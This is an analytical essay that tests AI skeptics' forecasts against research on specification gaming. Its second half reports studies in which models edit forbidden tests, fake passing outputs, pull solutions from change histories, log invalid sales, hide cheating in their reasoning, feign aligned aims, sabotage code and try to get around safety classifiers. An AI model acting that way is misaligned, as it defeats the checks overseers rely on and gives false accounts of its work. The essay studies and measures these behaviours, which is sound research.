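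Brooks grades his own forecasts and has given himself some leeway. In January 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing", for cases where a company seems to have done what he said would take longer but has not delivered what everyone was promising. His main example is the driverless taxi company Waymo, whose cars get help from remote human staff. But he has also made one forecast easier to refute. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) decided that services with remote helpers would count. He still expects the forecast to hold, because Waymo planned to reach only ten major cities in 2026.

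Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reprints the whole robotics and AI table with his comments. Four entries are about academics, journalists and investors noticing the limits of deep learning. One predicts a "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, which Brooks counts as a success because of large language models, though he admits that he had no idea what the thing would be. Another says that the press and researchers will stop treating the Turing test and Asimov's three laws of robotics as measures of progress. The remaining eight are about abilities:

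- dexterous hands
- finding the way around a cluttered home
- physical care for the elderly
- carrying a package from a van to inside the front door
- conversation with long-term memory
- an AI with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse
- a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog
- a robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans

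None of the 14 predictions concerns a system's objective, gaming, or values that conflict with ours. The one about a robot as faithful as a dog comes closest, since faithfulness depends partly on what an animal wants, and Brooks doesn't expect such a robot before 2048. His table on self-driving cars has one entry about moral choice. He predicts that during his lifetime no car with a built-in solution to the trolley problem (whom to hit when a crash is unavoidable) will use that solution in an accident. He is forecasting how rarely the dilemma comes up, and the forecast could be correct even if a car gamed some other part of its objective.

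Brooks's entry about the six-year-old is hard to reconcile with Steven Pinker's claim that reading people's intentions is part of intelligence. If Brooks is right, robots will work among people for decades without much idea of what people are. He would presumably say that such robots will also be too limited to do anything catastrophic, but that is a different reason for calm from Pinker's. Evidence that machines now understand people well would support Pinker's claim and weaken Brooks's.

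It would be unfair to read much into the gap. In 2018 Brooks nearly predicted that the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. He tries to forecast only in fields he knows, such as how long it takes to get a robot out of a laboratory and into people's homes. The table does show that a skeptic can publicly commit to forecasts spanning 32 years, so the lack of similar forecasts about gaming isn't due to any difficulty in making them in this format.

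### Keeping language models boxed in

Brooks came closer to the subject in March 2025, when he posted five predictions that run to 1 January 2036. He repeated them in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. In the one about language models, he predicted that models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be key to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid. He also predicted that language models will have "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". He wrote that nobody had yet invented these mechanisms for most applications, and he expected the "arms races" to be over them.

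Brooks's reasons concern made-up facts. He argues that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer, which is why lawyers have filed briefs citing precedents that don't exist. When he asked ChatGPT how to adapt a compiler to a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that Apple had never written. He concludes that companies can't release these models as they come out of training, and adds, "More training doesn't make things better necessarily. Boxing things in does."

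So Brooks expects raw models to be untrustworthy, unlike people who think a clever enough model will behave well unaided. A new case of specification gaming would therefore fit his prediction. The prediction would fail if, by the end of 2035, companies were selling language models for law, medicine and programming with very few safeguards around them, and customers could rely on the results. It would also be weakened if better training alone had made the models reliable.

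Someone would still have to decide how much mechanism is "lots". A hypothetical version that passes the clairvoyance test might be that, at the end of 2035, at least eight of the ten most widely used products built on language models will run a separate program that can block the model's outputs or actions. That would be easy to check, but people on both sides of the AI risk debate would probably think it likely, so the result would do little to show which side is right.

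Brooks also doesn't say that the boxes will hold, and an arms race suggests that they will need constant replacement. If models kept getting around their controls for a decade and companies kept building new ones, that would confirm what he wrote.

Brooks's example of successful boxing is the coding assistant, where he sees real progress within a narrow field. The example can also be used against him, because the search program around Codex was a mechanism too, and it selected the fake compiler over a partly working one. His wording covers both boxes that restrain a model and boxes that reward it for gaming. He calls the five predictions "directional", which is accurate. On the four-step scale, this one is an implied direction with a deadline.

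### Ng offers GPT-4 a nuclear war

Ng tested the scenario himself, which was unusual in this debate. He described the test in his newsletter in December 2023 (Ng (2023), in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*). GPT-4 lets users supply functions that the model can choose to call, and Ng supplied one that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war. He then told the model to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans are their biggest cause. He tried many variations of the prompt, but GPT-4 never called the function. It chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

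Business Today's *Google Brain cofounder says he tried to get ChatGPT to kill humanity* (2023) reported that the model refused to produce a plan to wipe out humanity, but Ng says he didn't ask for one. He gave it an innocent goal and a terrible means of achieving it. This makes the experiment more interesting, because a refusal to plan a massacre would only show that the model declines evil requests. His design closely resembles Stuart Russell's example of a climate controller that removes the human population, which Melanie Mitchell had dismissed four years earlier by arguing about what intelligence is.

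Ng concluded from this that today's models know that they should obey the law and avoid harm by default, and that the probability of an AI wiping us out by accident while pursuing a poorly specified goal "seems vanishingly small".

The experiment tests whether a model takes a goal in its prompt absurdly literally, and GPT-4 did not. This is good evidence against the idea that a machine told to "reduce emissions" would ignore everything else people care about. It is evidence about how the model acts as well as what it understands, because the model could call a function that supposedly worked.

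The strength of the evidence depends partly on the number of attempts, which Ng describes only as "numerous". By the formula for catching rare faults, 30 independent attempts would produce no calls about one time in 20 even if the true rate were almost 10 percent. Attempts that reword the same prompt are also not fully independent. A short run of trials can't establish that such calls are vanishingly rare, though this doesn't suggest that GPT-4 was inclined to start a war.

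A more serious limit is that nearly everyone would have predicted the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skeptic gives a 99 percent chance that GPT-4 never calls the function, and a worried person gives 95 percent. If GPT-4 never calls it, a reader who was 80 percent sure the skeptic was right should become about 81 percent sure. If GPT-4 calls it even once, the same reader should drop to about 44 percent. Ng deserves some credit for taking a real risk of embarrassment, but the result he got is only weak evidence for his view.

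The experiment also doesn't test gaming that a model learns in training. OpenAI hadn't rewarded GPT-4 for cutting emissions; Ng stated that goal in a prompt after training had finished. OpenAI had trained the model partly on people's judgements of its answers, and no reasonable judge would approve of starting a nuclear war. So training had rewarded the same behaviour that Ng hoped to see. Specification gaming appears when the rewarded behaviour differs from the desired behaviour, as it did for the boat that earned more points by circling a lagoon.

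Ng's letter credits the model's good behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its postscript explains that developers first learn a reward function that imitates people's preferences, then tune the model to produce outputs that score highly on it. A model may find outputs that score highly without being what people want. This happened with the simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera, which had been trained on human judgements in a similar way.

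An experiment closer to specification gaming would replace the nuclear function with something less conspicuous. A model could manage a simulated factory and earn reward for a low reading on an emissions meter. It could lower the reading by repairing a leaking valve, which is slow, or by recalibrating the meter, which is quick. Researchers could train the model for many rounds, see which method it settles on, and then test whether it does the same with a different meter in a different building. A model that passed Ng's test perfectly might still recalibrate the meter, because doing so lowers the reading without killing anyone.

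Ng referred to "today's models", so he did not forecast how later ones would behave. Anyone can repeat his test, though. He came close to claiming that leading models will not call a catastrophic function when given an innocent goal, which would have been a conditional forecast, the third step on the scale.

### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni thought that people could speculate about superintelligence forever and should look for warning signs instead. He proposed four in MIT Technology Review in 2020, calling them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. *Response to Oren Etzioni's How to know if artificial intelligence*, a forum post, reproduces the article with a critic's comments. Etzioni excluded victories at Go or poker because people had done most of the work of framing the problem, and the full Turing test because a machine that passed it would already have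 reached human level.

1. An AI formulates its own learning problems, as a teenager does who decides to learn to drive, notices that parallel parking is going badly and practises it.
2. Self-driving cars reach human level.
3. An AI doctor interviews patients, weighs complications and consults colleagues.
4. A system such as Amazon's Alexa holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic. At the time, Alexa could not work out what to do about a trophy that was too large for a carry-on bag.

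Etzioni's four canaries are all signs of what a machine can do. They don't show how it behaves when its objective is badly chosen, so specification gaming could get worse or better for ten years without affecting them. Choosing such signs makes sense if one thinks that only very capable machines are dangerous and that the first job is to get early warning of them.

The article does contain a prediction about safety. If a canary dies, Etzioni wrote, we will have "ample time" before human-level AI to design robust off-switches and to identify red lines that AI must not cross. This implies that designing an off-switch that a capable machine cannot get around would take less time than the period between a canary's death and the arrival of human-level AI, but Etzioni estimated neither length of time. The critic objects that he chose the canaries because their deaths would mean that human-level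 AI was near, which leaves little reason to expect that period to be long. Etzioni could answer that "near" might still mean ten or twenty years. Whether that would be enough depends on how long the off-switch takes to design, and the dispute about the coffee robot shows how widely experts disagree about whether an off-switch is a simple matter.

*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a note on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in Etzioni's favour that engineers who had put driverless cars and AI doctors into ordinary use would already have solved limited versions of the safety problem. It adds that whether their solutions would also work for much more general machines is a separate debate.

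Warning signs of this sort can themselves be gamed. Alexa's trophy problem is a Winograd schema, a puzzle in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. According to one comment on the forum post, the 2019 model GPT-2 had raised the best score by a language model on such puzzles from 63 to 71 percent, against about 92 percent for people. According to another, human-level accuracy would not be very impressive, because the fixed format leaves the puzzles exposed to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop measuring well once people aim at it. A developer who trains a model to pass the puzzles may set off the warning without the advance in AI that it was meant to detect.

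Chatbots now discuss rich topics at length, so at least the fourth condition seems to have been met, which would mean the time T has started. Etzioni's prediction therefore has a recognisable condition, but without a figure for "ample", even someone who knew the future couldn't say whether it had failed.

### One percent

Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent, "a tail risk worth considering", in a 2023 essay, as quoted by Steven Byrnes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They are more optimistic than almost anyone else in the field who has written at length about the technical arguments. Byrnes, who also wrote the critique of Yann LeCun's design, is much more pessimistic but welcomed the essay as substantive.

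Pope and Belrose's 1 percent estimate is more useful than "vanishingly small" because people can compare it with other numbers. But it is an estimate of extinction risk, which is compatible with any amount of gaming by coding agents, and nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened. To learn anything from the estimate before then, a reader would need to know what Pope and Belrose expect to see along the way and how much a surprise would change it.

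Their argument is a more useful source of testable predictions than their number. It relies on what they call white-box optimisation, meaning that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, while a parent or an employer can only reward and punish a person from outside. Belrose has said that the argument holds even if future AI does not resemble today's language models, as long as developers use some white-box method to align it. One might infer that specification gaming will decrease as developers get better at using this access.

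The inference holds only where developers can tell gaming from success, because training pushes a network towards whatever earns a good score. The team that trained the CoastRunners agent had full access to it, and training still pushed it into the lagoon. Precise control over a network is a great help if developers have the right measure, but otherwise it makes the network better at the wrong thing. The derived forecast would therefore have to be that where testers can reliably detect a kind of gaming, further training will nearly eliminate it rather than teach the model to hide it. Pope and Belrose's argument supports this forecast, and an experiment could test it.

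They did reject one kind of evidence in advance. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks quotes them as saying that jailbreaks, the tricks users play to bypass a model's safeguards, do not show that AI is hard to control. They have a point about gaming, since a jailbroken model does what its user wants. That objection doesn't apply to Codex's fake compiler, which nobody had asked for.

### Skeptics who gave probabilities

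The largest collection of numbers comes from anonymous participants in a forecasting project. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments on world events. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results and refers to participants by pseudonyms such as Flint and Zoe.

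At the end, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the median worried participant at 20 percent. Some of this gap is about timing. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Some of the skeptics therefore doubted that a catastrophe would happen by 2100 more than they doubted the danger itself, so their position differs somewhat from that of Pinker or LeCun.

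The organisers asked all participants to help find cruxes, events whose outcomes would be known by about 2030 and would change people's minds, and collected probabilities for 33 of them. Participants also estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if a given event happened. Dividing the odds of catastrophe after the event by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio their estimates imply. The table shows these ratios, calculated from Rosenberg and colleagues' figures, for three questions about misbehaving or dangerous AI, using the skeptic and the worried participant they chose as representative for each question.

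| Event by 2030 | Forecaster | Chance of the event | Catastrophe by 2100, now | Catastrophe, if the event happens | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Flint (skeptic) | 1% | 1.10% | 1.30% | 1.18 |
| | Riley (worried) | 55% | 30% | 35% | 1.26 |
| A leading model shows that it can deceive human experts over a long period | Blake (skeptic) | 10% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 1.10 |
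| | Zoe (worried) | 10% | 21% | 18% | 0.83 |
| An AI writes better AI-writing software unasked, and deploys it without permission | Ash (skeptic) | 10% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.20 |
| | Pascal (worried) | 75% | 9% | 10% | 1.12 |

These are real forecasts, with a date, a number and an observation. Flint and Riley differ widely on METR's finding, so the result would show which of them understood AI better. Blake and Zoe both forecast 10 percent on the deception question, so no outcome could favour one over the other.

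The last column suggests that evidence may not settle the argument. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would update on real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Flint gave METR's finding only a 1 percent chance of happening, but it would have raised Flint's estimate only from 1.1 to 1.3 percent. The worried participants would have moved about as little in relative terms, and Zoe would have become less worried. Some participants reasoned that if METR reported such a finding, the public demonstration would prompt governments to act. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest another reason why skeptics might hardly move, which is that someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely will expect most positive answers to be harmless cases that meet the wording of the question and little else. That concern is reasonable for any forecasting question, and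 meeting the wording but little else also describes specification gaming.

None of the three questions is directly about gaming. A model could learn to copy itself without ever cheating on a test. Even one that cheated on every test might not deceive experts for long. A further question does cover some gaming, though unintentionally. It was whether developers would try to shut down an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour, which was defined to include hacking. A model that broke into a server to improve its test score would count, whatever its motive.

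A skeptic called Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15 percent, and thought a few of his fellow skeptics would find this high. His estimate is about bad goals in general, and it is hard to imagine an observation that could test it in time to be useful.

A skeptic called Dean made the remark most directly about gaming, but he gave no number. He argued that power-seeking tends to make a system worse at its job. His example was bots in the video game Mario that stand still because doing nothing is the easiest way to satisfy a badly defined objective. His argument contains a testable idea, that systems that game their objectives will perform worse and so lose out to systems that don't.

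Whether Dean is right depends on what "perform" means. Under the earlier definition, gaming raises a system's score (S) but lowers how much of the designers' real aim it achieves (V). A person watching the Mario bot can see that V is low. But when developers compare two systems by score, the one gaming the score wins, as the circling boat did. Dean's idea should therefore hold where people judge the work directly, but not where they rely on the score. To test this, one group of engineers could choose between coding agents based on their test results, while another group chooses after using the agents' programs for a month.

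One survey put a date and a number on something that sounds like gaming, though it did not single out skeptics. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers which traits they expected in the AI systems of 2043. About four in five thought it likely or very likely that the systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. They had good reason to think so, since such systems already existed. But unexpected ways to achieve a goal include good Go moves and new proofs as well as faked tests, so a skeptic could agree with the majority without conceding anything about gaming.

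### The commitments side by side

The skeptics attached their firmest dates and numbers to forecasts about AI abilities, and gave neither in the remarks that came closest to specification gaming. The table lists what each person committed to and the step each statement reaches on the four-step scale.

| Person | Statement | What one would observe | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018 | Robots and AI will gain certain abilities by, or no earlier than, given years | Products and demonstrations | Various, to 2050 | Fourth for many entries, none about gaming |
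| Brooks, 2025 | Language models will need many mechanisms to keep them boxed in | How companies build their products | 1 January 2036 | Second, with a deadline but no threshold |
| Etzioni, 2020 | After a warning sign, there will be ample time to design off-switches | Four abilities, then the time to human-level AI | None | Third in form, but "ample" has no figure |
| Ng, 2023 | An AI is very unlikely to wipe us out by accident over a badly specified goal | Whether GPT-4 calls a catastrophic function | None | Second; a repeat on later models could reach the third |
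| Pope and Belrose, 2023 | The risk of extinction from AI is 1 percent | Extinction | None | Second |
| Flint, 2023 | There is a 1 percent chance that evaluators will find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | A report by METR or a similar group | 2030 | Fourth, but not about gaming |
| Blake, 2023 | There is a 10 percent chance that a leading model will show it can deceive experts over a long period | A public demonstration | 2030 | Fourth, but not about gaming |
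| Dean, 2023 | Power-seeking and gaming tend to make a system perform worse | Whether systems that game do worse work and lose out | None | Second, and directly about gaming |

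## Which findings from capable systems bear on these claims?

Since 2025, researchers have measured how often leading AI models game their tasks, and developers have published some of what their models did during testing. These findings can help test the forecasts that AI systems will act on what people meant and that developers will build in safeguards and catch faults early. They can't count against the claims of anyone who defines intelligence to include good behaviour.

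### Understanding the task and gaming it anyway

The forecast that capable models will recognise what people want has proved fairly accurate. Models that game a task can often describe the user's intention correctly, as o3 did all ten times METR asked about its GPU routine.

The forecast that models will then act on that intention has been less accurate, though how much less depends on the task. In its June 2025 report, METR found reward hacking in 30.4 percent of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, but in only 0.7 percent on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and the suggestion that o3 may have gamed RE-Bench more because it could see the scoring function there. The rate was more than forty times as high on RE-Bench, so a forecast of how often models will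 reward hack needs to specify the tasks.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks that a model cannot pass honestly. The researchers took existing tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as 5 from a function that should return 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input. The researchers told each model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore violates the description, whereas a pass on an ordinary task usually leaves some doubt about whether the model wrote the program honestly.

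GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects, and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9 percent.

Misunderstanding can't easily explain how the models passed. Some edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others returned an object that compares as equal to anything, or wrote a function that counted its calls and changed its answer to match each test. It is hard to write a function that returns 4 on the first call and 5 on the second without recognizing that the tests conflict.

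The models were under some pressure, because they could submit up to ten times and were told about each failed test. A human programmer might take this to mean that the boss just wants the tests to pass. But repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks only from 33 to 38 percent.

With a loose prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the conflicting puzzles, and with the strictest prompt on 1 percent. On the real software bugs, stricter wording lowered its rate only from 66 to 54 percent. A skeptic can fairly say that the loose puzzle prompt left unclear which of two demands came first, and that GPT-5 did the right thing once the prompt made this plain. That explanation works less well for the software bugs and for o3, which still cheated on 33 percent of the puzzles under the strictest prompt.

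Models also game tasks other than coding. Five of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built involve other kinds of work. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging invalid sales. In another, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance, but can raise its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. All the leading models they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed least often.

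Other measurements are more favourable to the skeptics. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools, reports that the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both Claude models also completed more than 86 percent of the tasks, so lack of skill doesn't explain why they used no exploits.

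Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions during use inside the company, monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic judged that these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. The share of tasks affected could be higher, because a completion is one output and a long task can involve hundreds. If each task took 200 completions and the attempts were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01 percent would affect about 2 percent of tasks. The figure also leaves out attempts that monitoring missed and gaming that breaks no restriction, such as writing a program to fit its tests.

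These findings are consistent with Pinker's expectation that clever machines will understand us, but they contradict, as a general rule, the further inference that such machines will nearly always comply. GPT-5 broke explicit instructions on more than half of the conflicting software tasks. Models may still seldom game ordinary work when an honest solution is within reach, and the findings don't settle that narrower claim. They don't test Mitchell's claim, because she thinks generally intelligent machines are decades or centuries away.

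### Do better models game less?

If intelligence brought good sense with it, gaming should decline as models improve, whereas those who worry about AI risk tend to expect it to get worse. Luo and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, provide the most recent comparison. They used language models to judge 3,810 runs in which models had passed tasks from five benchmarks. To confirm gaming, a judge needed evidence showing how the model had got around the task, that it had knowingly chosen to, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automated judges gave the same verdict on all 31.

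The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repair tasks. For each model, the table shows the share of passed tasks on which Luo and colleagues confirmed gaming in at least one passing attempt. Each company's newest model is listed last.

| Developer | Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
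| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In results up to the summer of 2026, gaming rose steeply with capability, but the next two models broke this pattern. Much of the gaming on these benchmarks consisted of finding the official solution in the project's change history. A model that stops doing this may fail the task instead, which removes the task from the comparison and makes the model look more honest than it is. Luo and colleagues checked for this using the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed. Fable 5 had gamed 67 percent of them, so most of the fall to Fable 5.1's 11 percent remains.

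They still call the comparison descriptive, because the models ran with different software and had different access to the internet and stored histories. Zero out of 96 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. A model that gamed its tasks without leaving evidence of intent would not appear in the last column.

It may help to split the gaming rate into two parts:

gaming rate = P(finds an exploit) × P(uses it, having found it).

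In a hypothetical example, a weak model finds an exploit on 10 percent of tasks and uses it 80 percent of the time, so it games 8 percent of tasks. A stronger model that finds one on 90 percent of tasks, and is equally willing to use it, would game 72 percent. If further training then cut its willingness to 5 percent without changing its skill, the rate would fall to 4.5 percent. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how often models find exploits and how often they use them separately, but one would expect a rise followed by a sudden fall if capability mainly affects finding exploits and training mainly affects using them.

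Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more direct evidence that reinforcement learning increases gaming. They compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed more in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere, perhaps because much of the training was on code. Some of the increase reflects skill, since several of the models without the additional training couldn't get far enough into the harder tasks to game them.

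Two other comparisons favour the better models. Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, though even the best had one. But their measure also counts programs that are just badly put together, and better models write fewer of those. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a gaming rate of 37.5 percent on impossible coding problems, against 45 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt told the models not to game, the rates were 20 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer screen, Opus 4.6 had a higher rate with this kind of prompt than without it, 31.6 percent against 24.

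Neither side's simple rule fits all of these findings. Skeptics can cite GPT-6 Astra, and their opponents can cite GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models are highly capable, so capability alone can't explain the difference between them.

### Safeguards added afterwards

LeCun's claim about simple safeguard terms concerned grave threats from machines that don't exist yet, so a coding model that looks up the answers can't refute it. Such a model can still be evidence about how engineers handle a known problem. Developers knew about specification gaming long before the boat-racing example, and METR had publicly reported it in o3 by June 2025. Companies still released Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about a year later.

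The simplest safeguard against specification gaming is to tell the model not to do it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four open models were trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The prompt described three ways to cheat, using one of five framings that ranged from asking the model to use them to forbidding their use. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating, but all four models still learned to cheat. When the framing discouraged cheating, the models often hid or disguised it in their written reasoning, and in one case presented the exploits as a way of preventing reward hacking.

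The coffee robot example helps explain this result. Unlike LeCun's safeguard terms, a sentence in a prompt prohibiting cheating doesn't change the score. If cheating still earns the reward, training will tend to favour it over obedience. To turn the prohibition into a safeguard term, designers would need a scorer that can detect cheating and subtract points for it.

Some practical safeguards work much better. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the impossible software tasks fell almost to zero, though the models also did worse on the ordinary versions. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from using other tricks. Letting the model stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had a much smaller effect on Claude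 Opus 4.1. LeCun could fairly call these measures simple, but their designers knew exactly which kind of cheating they wanted to stop. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues make this point about their own prohibitions, which named the exploit in each setting. They expect such prompts to be less effective in real use, where nobody knows all the exploits in advance.

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) shows how hard it can be to guess the right safeguard. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations where nobody had rewarded misbehaviour, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage code.

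Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three other measures helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third measure, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Few designers would have thought of giving permission as a safeguard, and researchers learned that it could help only by experimenting on a model that had already gone wrong.

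The best evidence that people can correct known faults comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They used teams of AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, as researchers. Each team worked on one of ten failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program then scored the result. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

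On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

fraction closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents' objective was the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and left a third unchanged would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it a third. This guarded against gaming because agents couldn't ignore a difficult benchmark and still score well. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

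For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training.

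Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven failures the humans worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

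The agents sometimes gamed the experiment too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a better score through random variation. The designers had planned carefully against gaming but left a gap, which they found by reviewing the runs afterwards. No method they reported came from cheating.

These results support "fixable" but not "avoidable in advance". Every failure in the study already had public benchmarks, so somebody had noticed it, described it and worked out how to measure it before the agents started. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a problem for their approach, since without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. The benchmark they kept hidden was a new test of a known failure. To test avoidance, researchers could leave one failure, such as reward hacking,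 out of the training and the briefing, let the agents work on the other nine, and then measure the tenth. If reward hacking fell as much as the others, that would be evidence that general safeguards cover cases nobody listed.

Some failures may have no trustworthy benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could therefore produce a convincing safety case with a serious error that neither they nor their human supervisors would notice.

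Luo and colleagues ran a small version of the process in which designers close one gap and testers look for the next. When they found that models had reached hidden answers, they blocked the route the models had used, but in one case the same information was still available by another route. They then widened the repairs and let models try again. In three case studies, no model got through the final version. LeCun would expect this result, but three repairs to test environments are a small sample, and the models had no power to resist the repairs.

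The findings also fit Pope and Belrose's argument reasonably well. It implies that training can nearly eliminate gaming that testers can reliably detect, and GPT-6 Astra's result on SWE-Bench Pro would fit if OpenAI trained the behaviour out. But Luo and colleagues don't establish what caused the result, and the model may instead have become harder to catch.

The evidence is therefore consistent with LeCun's confidence that faults can be fixed when people can measure them. It contradicts the stronger idea that competent engineers would avoid such faults from the start, at least for language models. It does not test his guardrails for objective-driven AI or his claim that nobody will build an existential threat by accident.

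### A measurement with three answers

People can catch faulty systems before they matter only if someone can tell how capable those systems are. METR had trouble doing this in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating.

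Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds on 3 out of 10, so its time horizon is probably below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 7 out of 10, and the horizon is probably longer. If the evaluators throw out the four tasks, it succeeds on 3 out of 6, which puts the horizon at about 20 hours. The table gives the actual estimates from METR (2026).

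| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Anyone who looked only at the raw score would have thought the model more than 20 times as capable as METR's usual rule implied. The skeptic Dean expected gaming to make a system perform worse, but in this case it made the system look better until somebody read the records.

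But METR did read them, and that counts in favour of the filter. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software, and it regarded the detection as good news. If evaluators could see this misbehaviour, they would probably also see something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR gave some of the credit to OpenAI for monitoring its models in internal use, for sharing incidents, and for not training the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

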